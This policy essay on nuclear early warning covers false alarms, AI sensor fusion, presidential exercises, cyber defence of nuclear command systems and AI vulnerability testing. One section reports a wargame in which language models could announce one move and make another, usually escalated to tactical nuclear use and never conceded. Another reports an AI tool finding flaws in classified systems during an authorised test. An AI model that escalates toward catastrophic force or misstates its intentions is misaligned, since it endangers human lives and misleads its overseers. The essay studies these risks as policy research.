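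Five days after the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. The American reply took nearly three weeks and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A State Department adviser thought the reply "gratuitously snotty". If officials could not give a frank explanation in three weeks of peace, a good telephone line alone will not enable them to give one in seven minutes. Leaders and their staffs would need to agree beforehand on what they would tell each other about a false alarm, and to practise doing it.

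### What AI fusion would change

AI's strongest advantage in warning is handling more data than people can. A large satellite fleet will produce far more detections than today's, and each satellite will pass a target on to the next as it moves. Conventional tracking software can do much of this, but a learned model may be better at picking out a faint object against a busy background or separating warheads from decoys. A model used to find broken sensors, as Agahi suggests, might also detect faults that engineers had not anticipated and so had written no rules for.

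The historical false alarms are weak evidence for using AI. In 1979 and 1980, a simple rule that compared the missile count on the display with the count from the sensors would have exposed the errors. Officers made that comparison themselves, and in 1979 they did so within about a minute. Most of the remaining time went to conferring and following procedures, which a faster model would not have shortened. In 1983, a model trained on earlier satellite data might have made the same mistake, because the new satellite system had probably never recorded that kind of reflection. In 1995, a model would have needed the notice that the radar crews did not receive.

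AI fusion could also weaken the independence that makes two sensors valuable. Suppose a satellite reports a launch and a radar picks up a faint, doubtful track. A model that combines all the data will rate the track as more likely to be a missile because of the satellite report. This is reasonable for producing one overall estimate, but if the screen shows "satellite: launch" and "radar: missile", an officer will see two confirmations even though the second rests largely on the first. In the illustrative example, the officer would think the chance of an attack was 91 percent when it might be close to 1 percent.

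People and older software can make the same mistake. A radar operator who has heard about a satellite alarm, for example, may see missiles in a doubtful track. In a learned model, such a link between sensors may be hard to find, because no programmer wrote a rule that makes it rely on one sensor when judging the other. A bad update could also change how the model interprets every sensor at once.

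Engineers can reduce this danger by giving each sensor its own software, which analyses that sensor's data without access to data from the others. Officers should be able to see the separate results beside the combined one. Testers could put a false launch into the satellite data alone and check whether the radar's result changed. If it did, the two would not be independent, even if the combined estimate was accurate in ordinary use.

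Higgins suggests using several models trained on different data, and keeping warning systems able to work without AI if it fails. Keeping the older system running also preserves the comparison that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. This costs more, because crews have to maintain two systems and practise with both, and the older one would be tempting to cut after the model had performed well for some years. Long may be right that AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms to today's system, but that depends heavily on whether the military keeps an independent way to check the model.

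## Can leaders be trained for the decision?

Even with the best warning system, a president still has to act on its reports, possibly for the first time. Missile crews drill constantly, and U.S. Strategic Command holds an annual nuclear command exercise, Global Thunder. But most presidents seem to have had briefings and little or no practice.

### Which presidents have rehearsed

Every president from Kennedy to Reagan received a briefing on the nuclear war plan, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Nixon had his within days of taking office, but Reagan waited 13 months for a full one. A briefing can also mislead, as the outline for Reagan's did by listing choices that military leaders had ruled out, such as sparing capital cities. Launch under attack was supposed to be optional but had become almost automatic. If Reagan had asked in an exercise to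 spare Moscow, someone would have had to tell him that the plan did not allow it.

Documents posted by the National Security Archive in 2024 show that Jimmy Carter was the first president to take part in a simulated nuclear attack. On 6 October 1977 he joined a secret conference call, code-named Ivory Item, about an imaginary Soviet missile attack. The Joint Chiefs had been practising for the call since May. They chose land-based missiles for the scenario because submarine-launched missiles would have left too little time to talk.

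The call went badly, but it exposed two problems. More than 20 people were on the line, and Carter did not know most of them. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered him asking how he could take advice from people he could not identify. Carter also found the handbook of attack options too complicated. War planners had written it after years of guessing what a president would want to see, "without a single clue from the President", as his staff put it. Afterwards the White House cut the number of participants, and the planners simplified the options. In November Carter and his advisers went through several more drills.

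It isn't known what Carter decided during the exercise, or whether taking part would have improved his judgement in a real attack. The documented benefit was better procedures. Staff officers had rehearsed the call for months without fixing these problems, probably because they already knew the handbook and one another.

Retired Lt. Gen. Dan Karbler, who advised the makers of *A House of Dynamite* and acted in it, believes Reagan was the last president to take part in such an exercise. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* quotes him from a CBS segment. But the political scientist Sharon Weiner told senators in 2021 that only Carter had done so, and that every other president had sent a delegate.

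Karbler and Weiner disagree partly about what counts as participation. In November 1981 Reagan went through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon. The following March he sat in on parts of a large exercise, Ivy League 82, in which former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president. Karbler is right about Reagan if a walk-through or observing counts, but Weiner is closer to the truth if participation means making the president's decisions in a full exercise.

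Neither can rule out a later, secret exercise. After Ivory Item, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the commanders who had taken part to destroy any tapes or transcripts. A president who rehearsed under similar rules in the 1990s might have left no public trace.

Weiner's testimony "shocked" Sen. Angus King, who was chairing the hearing, and Congress tried to change the practice. Pincus's *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved in Nuclear Drills?* compared the two versions of the defence bill for fiscal 2022. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to require every president to join a large nuclear command exercise in the first year of each term. The Senate committee's version required "senior civilian and military officials" to take part, so a president could send someone else. Karbler evidently knew of no president who had taken part since, whatever wording the two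 chambers agreed on.

Senior deputies do sometimes rehearse. The Washington Times (2020) reported that in February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper played himself in a war game at STRATCOM in which American and Russian forces exchanged nuclear strikes in Europe. The Pentagon said the exercise was only a demonstration.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Because presidents rarely rehearse, researchers have had to study other people. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the president's codes. Between September and December 2021, they ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

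*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads the participant to a secure room where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. Missiles are apparently on their way, and the American missiles in silos will be lost unless the president launches them in time. Advisers offer three ways to strike back and warn that some of the information is uncertain. The participant can decline all three, but has to think of that themselves. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes for the launch order, so the participant never learns whether the attack was real.

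Most participants chose to launch, but accounts differ on how many. Press reports put the share at 90 percent of 79 people. In a late 2021 Guardian article, reposted by ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share at two-thirds. If both figures described the same 79 people, they would differ by about 18 participants, too many to be a rounding error. The higher figure may come from one group or an early count, and the lower one from a larger set of participants.

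The researchers' public summaries give no percentages. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, due for release in December 2025, so other researchers should be able to count the choices. Until someone does, it is safer to say that a clear majority launched than to quote 90 percent.

Weiner said participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but "there was pressure to make a decision anyway". She also found that participants fell back on familiar language about protecting military forces and paid less attention to saving lives. She and Kütt conclude that presidents may not weigh costs and benefits as calmly as American nuclear policy assumes.

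The result is good evidence that intelligent, untrained people can choose nuclear retaliation within minutes on a warning they know might be wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about presidents. Participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched because they felt they were supposed to in a simulation about launching nuclear weapons. A real president would also know some of the advisers and might have followed the crisis for weeks.

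The study also cannot show whether training helps, because it did not compare trained and untrained people in the same scenario. Richard Burt, a former arms control negotiator, said after trying the simulation that "you walk into that simulation and come out a changed person". The experience may well have changed him, but that does not show he would make a better decision.

### How the list of options affects the choice

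In later surveys, Weiner tested one feature of the simulation, the list of options. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch" than when it offered only strikes, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they had wanted to hold back all along but, without that option, did not think to reject the whole list.

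Adding another strike to the options can have the opposite effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, who were asked to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. Some people chose between not striking and a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians. Others had a third option, a strike that killed two million. More people chose the smaller strike when the larger one was on the list, because it looked mild by comparison. Marketers call this a decoy effect.

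These surveys had no alarm or countdown, and the decoy experiment was about using nuclear weapons first, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a president under attack. But time pressure seems more likely to increase people's reliance on the list than to reduce it.

In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. They also propose checklists, advisers whose job is to challenge the case for launching, and advance training in weighing the enormous consequences of a launch.

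Listing the option to do nothing in the president's handbook is probably more dependable than training a president to remember it, since a president may forget a lesson from three years ago. Weiner sees no harm in adding the option. Some strategists would disagree, because an enemy that heard of the change might think the president less likely to retaliate. But the president has always been free to do nothing, and an enemy would be unlikely to risk its survival on a change to the handbook. No list of options is neutral, and one that offers only strikes already pushes the president toward striking.

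### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor at King's College London, is the best-known test of the idea that software might be a better judge than easily swayed people. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all.

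On every turn, each model:

1. assessed the situation and its opponent;
2. predicted the opponent's next move;
3. announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen.

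At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for use against military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the difference. Still, anyone testing a model as an adviser for a nuclear crisis should include deadlines, because a model that seems restrained without one might not be when the president has seven minutes to decide.

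Reports of the study sometimes misstate the main result. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95 percent as threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes it as actual use. In the paper, both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of games, and at least one side used tactical weapons, also in 95 percent.

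Critics have focused on the games' rules. A senior RAND researcher quoted in *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) asked whether the design encouraged escalation. It probably did, since the more aggressive move usually won territory. The models also read that one leader had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk and, in some scenarios, that the opportunity might not come again. Skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, points out that the leaders' personalities, the forces and the intelligence assessments were the same in every game.

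Payne replies in the paper that the settings cannot have dictated the results, because the models behaved very differently in identical settings. This is a good argument that the settings did not cause the differences between models, but it does not show that all three would have been as aggressive under rules that rewarded compromise.

The accident rule matters most for the three all-out wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the software turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this too, but wrongly writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it.

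The models' 95 percent and the 90 percent reported for people in The Nuclear Biscuit measure different things, so they don't show that models and people are about equally dangerous.

| | The Nuclear Biscuit | King's College London simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Students and policy professionals | Three language models |
| Situation | Warning of a nuclear attack already under way | A crisis in which either side could use nuclear weapons first |
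| Number of decisions | One | Up to 40 for each side |
| What the percentage counts | People who chose to retaliate | Games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons |

Counting games also makes the models look more aggressive than counting players would. Each game had two players, which makes 42 players in total, counting each game separately. Based on the rates Payne gives for each model, 32 of the 42 players, or 76 percent, used nuclear weapons at some point.

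Repeated turns raise the figure further. Suppose a player has a 10 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and a game lasts 15 turns, which is close to the average. The player would use one in about 79 percent of games. If two such players acted independently, at least one of them would use one in about 96 percent of games. So a figure like Payne's could come from players who hold back on nine turns out of ten. The risk doesn't build up this way for someone who decides only once, as in The Nuclear Biscuit.

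A fair comparison would give people and models the same scenario, information and rules. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that came closer, giving national security experts and language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but they were older than the models Payne tested, and newer models have since replaced those too. The American surveys are also a reason not to assume that people have a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons that models lack. In a 2017 survey described by Scientific American, about half of respondents would have approved a nuclear strike on Iran that saved 20,000 American troops, even if it killed two million Iranians.

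### Training people to question AI advice

A president is more likely to hear a model's conclusions than to let it make the decision. The danger then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience.

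If this pattern holds for leaders, a one-hour briefing on AI might make a wary president overconfident. But the participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured what they already knew about AI instead of teaching them. People who choose to learn a lot about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so teaching a president about AI might not have the same effect.

Direct evidence on training comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues (2000) had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those trained about automation bias were less likely to follow the aid when it gave a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted, but they were no better at noticing problems the aid failed to report. Teams of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

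Following a wrong instruction is like believing a false alarm, so these results offer some hope that training could help a president or a warning officer resist a false alarm. They offer less hope that training would help people notice evidence a model leaves out, which is another reason to show officers each sensor's results separately. The result for teams also suggests that the two-person rule may help less when both officers rely on the same software.

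Flying a simulated aircraft differs greatly from nuclear command, and the automation of 2000 could not generate explanations or respond to objections. A language model can generate fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which might make the answer harder to reject. The military could test this by repeating the experiment with warning officers and the software they would use.

### What leaders should practise

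The House committee's proposal for one large exercise in the first year of each term is a reasonable minimum. It would take little of a president's time: Reagan was invited to watch the launch decision in the Ivy League 82 exercise for half an hour. But a president who rehearsed only once, in the first spring, might face a crisis more than three years later with new advisers, having half forgotten the checklist. A short unannounced call once or twice a year would help more, and would also test whether the right people could be reached.

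What presidents rehearse matters more than how often they do it. The military has good reason to practise the whole sequence through to launch, because it must be able to carry out an order. But if presidents simply join those exercises, they may learn that an alarm means an attack and that the exercise succeeds when they choose a strike. Ivory Item had this flaw, as its briefing materials covered three responses to a surprise attack, at least two of which were major nuclear strikes.

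In reality, every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. Exercises for leaders should therefore include false alarms, without telling the president in advance which kind to expect. A scenario could copy the huge false attack of 1979 or the five missiles of 1983. Some scenarios should contain a real attack, or the president would learn to dismiss every warning. Evaluators should judge the questions the president asks more than the final choice:

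- Have two independent kinds of sensor detected the missiles?
- Which forces would survive if the president waited?
- Did a model produce or filter any part of this assessment, and what do the sensors show without it?
- What would change the commander's mind?

Carter's staff planned scenarios in which sensors failed or saboteurs had cut the ground links to the warning satellites. In one exercise, according to a former White House official, the team playing the Soviet Union destroyed so many command and intelligence centres that "the exercise ground to a halt". Such a failure can be more useful than a smooth exercise if someone fixes what went wrong.

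Deputies and successors need the same practice. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could learn to point out during the call that waiting is possible. Carter's vice president, Walter Mondale, took part in Ivory Item. In Ivy League 82, the imaginary attack killed the president, which let officials test how a successor would take over. But a former head of the CIA stood in for the vice president, and using a stand-in doesn't prepare the person who would have to take over. Deputies are easier to train than presidents because their schedules are less crowded and Congress can more readily set duties for defence officials.

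Teaching leaders about AI would work best inside these exercises. A president who believes a model's confident summary and then sees radar data that contradicts it will probably remember the experience better than a lecture on how language models work. The exercises should also include cases where the model is right and the officers are wrong, so that leaders learn to judge the advice rather than simply distrust it.

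The most practical obstacle is that leaders may refuse to take part. A general on the Joint Staff told Carter's aides that Nixon had avoided the war plans and Ford was "hardly enthusiastic". Reagan disliked the subject but agreed promptly when his staff asked. Congress can require participation by law, but it has few ways to enforce this against a president who cancels at the last minute or sends a delegate. It could at least require the White House to report whether the president took part.

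Presidents also have a sensible reason to be wary of exercises. A leak that the president had refused to retaliate in an exercise might encourage an enemy, and a leak that the president had killed fifty million simulated people would be a political disaster. The order to destroy the records of Ivory Item dealt with this problem, but it also destroyed evidence that could have improved later exercises. Evaluators could instead keep a secret list of faults in the procedures without recording what the president chose.

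Another worry is that practice will make launching feel normal. A 1983 war game called Proud Prophet offers a little evidence against this. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs followed the standard policies, and the imaginary war killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. Paul Bracken, who has written about the game, argues that it made the Reagan administration more cautious. Much of the official report is still secret, so his account is hard to check. The game also followed a crisis all the way to its consequences, which may teach something quite different from a drill that stops at the launch order.

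Researchers could test the training before asking a president to try it. They could recruit former officials and current deputies, give half of them practice with false alarms, and then put everyone through a simulation like The Nuclear Biscuit. If training cut the share who launched on a false alarm from 90 to 70 percent, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Everyone would also have to face a real attack in the simulation, to show whether the training had taught people to tell real attacks from false alarms or had only made them slower to launch.

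## Can warning systems be defended against cyberattack without AI?

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began as accidents in NORAD's computers. An enemy who got into such computers might cause a false alarm on purpose or hide a real attack. Most known defences need no AI, but AI has become good at finding weaknesses in software, which makes it harder for defenders to avoid using it.

### What a cyberattack could do to warning

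An attacker could create a false warning by adding missiles that do not exist to the data officers see, or block a real warning so that the president hears of the missiles late or not at all. An attacker could also make officers lose confidence in a system that still works. Officers who recently found false data on a display might doubt a true warning, or a report that nothing is coming.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers cyberattacks that undermine trust in data the most dangerous. A modern warning system has so many sensors that tampering with one achieves little, because data from the others would contradict it. But all the sensors send their data to a few processing centres, where an attacker who altered it could affect the system's overall assessment. Operators may not understand how an algorithm in these centres reaches its results, so after finding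 one small manipulation they may distrust everything it produces.

It is less obvious how distrust would lead to a launch, since officers who doubt their data have usually held back. Schneider herself notes that people tend to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The danger is greater if a government has already put its forces on alert or let commanders launch on their own authority. A government might also interpret the loss of its warning system as the start of an attack.

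Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that secretly taking control of NC3 would be extremely difficult, but that even trying could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. An intruder who meant only to look around might crash a display at a critical moment.

### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

By spying on a rival's warning system, a government could learn what the system can detect, how well it works and whether the rival believes an attack is coming. But an intruder who can read data on a network may already have much of the access needed to change or block that data. Engineers who discover the intruder's code can work out what it has done, but not what its owner plans to do next. They can study it for weeks in peacetime, but in a crisis their government may have to assume that the intruder is preparing to disable the warning system before an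 attack.

Networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces make such mistakes more likely. Schneider cites James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, who argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would want to attack the other's shared systems to win the conventional fighting. Either side could lose much of its nuclear command even if the other didn't intend it.

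The victim might also blame the wrong country. Cortino and Murphy (2026) warn in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that a state could mistake AI-enabled harassment of parts of NC3 for an attack on its nuclear capabilities, and that false clues could point to someone else. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that attacking US NC3 would be highly escalatory. Such statements may deter a deliberate attack, but not an intruder who doesn't know that a computer belongs to NC3.

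### Defences that need no AI

| Defence | How it helps | How modernisation can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Outsiders have no direct route in | New links to other networks create routes |
| Diverse hardware and software | One flaw does not defeat every system | Shared commercial parts spread the same flaw |
| Control of suppliers | Enemies find it harder to plant flaws before delivery | More subcontractors handle parts and code |
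| Manual fallback | Crews can work by voice and on paper | Crews lose the skills, or new equipment has no manual mode |
| Independent testing | Outsiders find flaws that the builders missed | Testers face more code and more frequent updates |
| Practice with degraded systems | Crews learn to spot bad data and carry on | Crews must learn how both old and new equipment fail |

A warning system can't be completely isolated, because it has to receive sensor data and engineers have to update its software. Engineers can install links whose hardware passes data in only one direction, which prevents an intruder from sending commands back along the same link. False sensor data can still come in, so it is still necessary to compare independent sensors, ideally over separate networks.

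*Diversity* forces an attacker to find a different way into each system. Schneider also looks at how the parts of a network connect. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them can keep working after losing some. In Schneider's analysis, a spread-out network that is separate from conventional forces resists cyberattack best, but it is also the least efficient and most expensive type. A government that can't afford one can concentrate on protecting its few hubs, but it then depends on its defenders to keep every attacker out.

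Manual fallback can be quick. In 1979, officers took about a minute to establish that the sensors had detected no missiles. Crews could make the same check by phoning a radar site, provided they practise it and the call does not travel over the network they suspect has been compromised.

U.S. Strategic Command could use its annual deterrence exercise to train crews to spot false data, by putting some on one display without telling them which one. The U.S. Code already requires its commander to report any faults that the exercise exposes in nuclear command, control and communications or in leaders' decision-making.

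Modernisation will change most of these defences. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. Cortino and Murphy write that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that may not be proven in wartime.

In 2020 Breaking Defense reported a speech by Lt. Gen. James Dawkins of the Air Force, who said that the next generation of NC3 "must be linked" to the military's wider project to connect sensors and weapons. He also described a "thin line" of hardened communications that has to work even in a nuclear war. The military could keep the thin line simple and separate while modernising the rest. But officers would normally look first at the modernised network, which carries more data, so false data there could still start a crisis.

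Old equipment is not necessarily safer. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, say current warheads contain little vulnerable computing because they are old. Warheads due after 2030 may contain more. Old NC3 equipment may also give attackers fewer ways in, but it breaks down, and the engineers who understand it retire. New equipment can encrypt its messages and record what every user does.

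Commercial components involve a similar trade-off. Many customers look for flaws in a popular product, and the manufacturer can fix those flaws for all of them. But an attacker can also buy the product and practise attacking it for years.

### What American law requires

Section 499 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the heads of STRATCOM and U.S. Cyber Command to jointly assess, at least once a year, whether nuclear command and control could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other likely attacker. They must also recommend improvements. Each commander must state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would withstand a "top tier cyber threat", and they must explain the technical basis for their conclusions. Their report goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and an oversight council to the defense secretary, who sends it to Congress.

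The first assessment was classified, but it alarmed Congress, according to Breaking Defense. A law passed in January 2021 gave the Pentagon until that October to produce a schedule and budget for carrying out the recommendations. The Pentagon also had to specify who was responsible for defending the system.

Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 goes further. It requires a team of senior officers from the armed services, STRATCOM, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to improve the cyber defence of NC3. The team's leader had until December 2024 to draw up a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", with plans and milestones. The law says that it must include:

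- zero trust, an approach in which users and devices have to prove who they are even when they are already inside the network;
- analysis of detailed records from individual computers and the network;
- tools for quickly investigating and repairing a suspected break-in.

Zero trust suits a network that an intruder may already have entered. But every identity check can fail and delay a legitimate order. A security tool that cuts off suspicious computers could also cut off a working warning display during an attack. Engineers would need to test for these failures as carefully as they test whether the tools stop intruders.

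Another law, the U.S. Code's *Strategic cybersecurity program*, requires an NSA office to look for weaknesses across entire missions, including nuclear deterrence. The office also reviews plans for new systems before the Pentagon approves their full development, while changing a design is still fairly cheap.

Two of these duties are due to end soon. As amended in 2021, Section 499 lapses on 31 December 2027, and the Section 1512 team disbands on 31 October 2028 unless the defense secretary extends it. Yet the Air Force does not expect its new airborne command post to be ready until the mid-to-late 2030s, according to Cortino and Murphy. Congress would do well to extend both duties until the main new systems have been in service for some years.

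### What auditors have said publicly

The most detailed public findings are about weapons in general. According to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), which summarizes a GAO report, Pentagon testers routinely found serious flaws in weapons under development. Using fairly simple tools, testers took control of systems and went largely unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. The officials in charge of these weapons told GAO they believed their systems were secure.

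These findings are eight years old and do not show that NC3 had the same flaws, but they illustrate why the confidence statements under Section 499 need independent tests to support them. The people who run a system may sincerely believe it is safe because nobody has yet tried hard enough to break in.

Auditors have said much less about NC3 itself. In 2019 the Pentagon's testing office mentioned a special review of NC3, but said only that leaders had received the results and were paying much more attention to the subject. In 2022 GAO found that NNSA had "little assurance" that its subcontractors were protecting sensitive information, but that finding concerned warhead makers. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General opened a more relevant audit, on how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). Outsiders would learn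 more from even a short public summary of its results than from the earlier reports.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Fear of a cyberattack could itself be dangerous if it led a government to strike first or hand over control of its weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players were senior professionals, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

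Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Some learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. For some teams both were true, and for the rest neither was.

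| Team's condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and every team that used them in the second had an exploit. Being vulnerable seems to have made players more cautious, partly because some doubted that their own weapons would work. Having an exploit made them bolder. In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams included disabling the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those intended to use a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit planned such an attack anyway.

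Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent may amount to about three teams and could easily be due to chance. The split between teams with and without an exploit is much less likely to be due to chance.

"Many" of the vulnerable teams also planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. The paper does not give a number. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders". Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Under that plan, commanders who mistook a computer fault for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

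The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to see how players would behave in the worst case. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and real leaders would have much more to lose. The exploit blocked launches rather than falsifying warnings, so the game is weak evidence of how leaders would react to corrupted warning data. But the game gives a government that wants to keep launch decisions with its leader another reason to protect its communications. Leaders who trust that their orders will get through have less reason to delegate or automate those decisions.

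### AI for attackers and for testers

Attackers as well as defenders can use AI to find weaknesses. In June 2026 more than 100 security experts told the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely so, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of the experts said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, to check software for flaws. Attackers can use such models too, and they could study the commercial infrastructure that American NC3 partly relies on.

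Defences that need no AI still matter. Strong passwords and encryption would have fixed some of the flaws GAO described in 2018. But a foreign intelligence service could use AI to search for undiscovered flaws, and good practice cannot repair a flaw that the defender doesn't know about.

A US government test suggests that AI can find such flaws quickly. In June an American official told the Associated Press that the AI tool Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Sen. Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had earlier told a hearing that the tool broke into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours.

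Warner's description is stronger than the official's, because breaking into a system takes more than finding a flaw in it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, makes clear that the test was an authorised exercise, not an outside attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* adds that it was unclear whether an attacker could have used the flaws immediately. The public accounts also do not establish whether the test included NC3 or how much access the model had at the start. But if a model can find flaws this quickly, testers who work without one will probably miss some that an enemy could find.

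Using AI to test warning software is very different from using it to produce a warning, although strictly speaking any defence that depends on a model counts as using AI. A tester can give the model a copy of the software in a laboratory and have it list suspected flaws, which engineers check before changing anything. If the model is wrong, the engineers lose some time, whereas a wrong answer from a model in the warning chain could reach the president within minutes.

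Offline testing still has risks:

- A bad repair could introduce a new fault, so engineers should review and test every change, including those an AI suggests.
- A list of flaws in NC3 would be extremely valuable to an enemy, so the model should run on isolated computers, and few people should see the results.
- If the model finds nothing, officials may conclude that the software is safe when the model has simply missed something.

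Live monitoring is harder to classify. A model could read the records that Section 1512 calls for and flag unusual behaviour to a security team. That is fairly close to offline testing as long as people decide how to respond. If the model could disconnect a computer by itself, a mistake might leave warning officers without data, so the military should treat such a model as part of the warning chain. The military could draw the line at models whose mistakes could change or remove what officers see before a person has checked the model's output.

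An AI model can also become unavailable. In June Anthropic disabled its newest models for all customers, saying it did so to comply with a government order. Unlike a laboratory, which can wait or switch to another model, a warning system that depended on one company's model could not wait for it to return.

A government can therefore keep AI out of the warning chain and still use AI to look for flaws in it. It could also test the chain without AI, but it would then give up a tool that its attackers are likely to have.

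### Promises to leave nuclear command alone

Nuclear-armed states could also agree not to attack each other's NC3 through cyberspace. They could ban all intrusions, including spying, or allow spying but ban changing or blocking anything. Governments might accept the narrower ban more readily, but it would not help a state that finds an intruder and cannot tell what the intruder is planning.

The wargame suggests that promises not to attack NC3 would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. In the first scenario, teams with an exploit used it about half as often if they were vulnerable themselves. In the second, vulnerable teams were no less likely to use it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a norm against such attacks may be difficult to reach, and that states would have to restrain themselves with no real way to check that others were doing the same.

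An agreement not to hack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government can copy, hide or delete malicious code in seconds, and to prove it had none, it would have to open its most secret computers to a rival. A state that found an intruder might not be able to prove who sent it, and an accusation could reveal how the state detects intruders. The two sides would also have to agree on which systems count as NC3. Listing every satellite and cable that serves both nuclear and conventional forces would reveal targets to an enemy, while a vague definition would let each side claim that its target was conventional.

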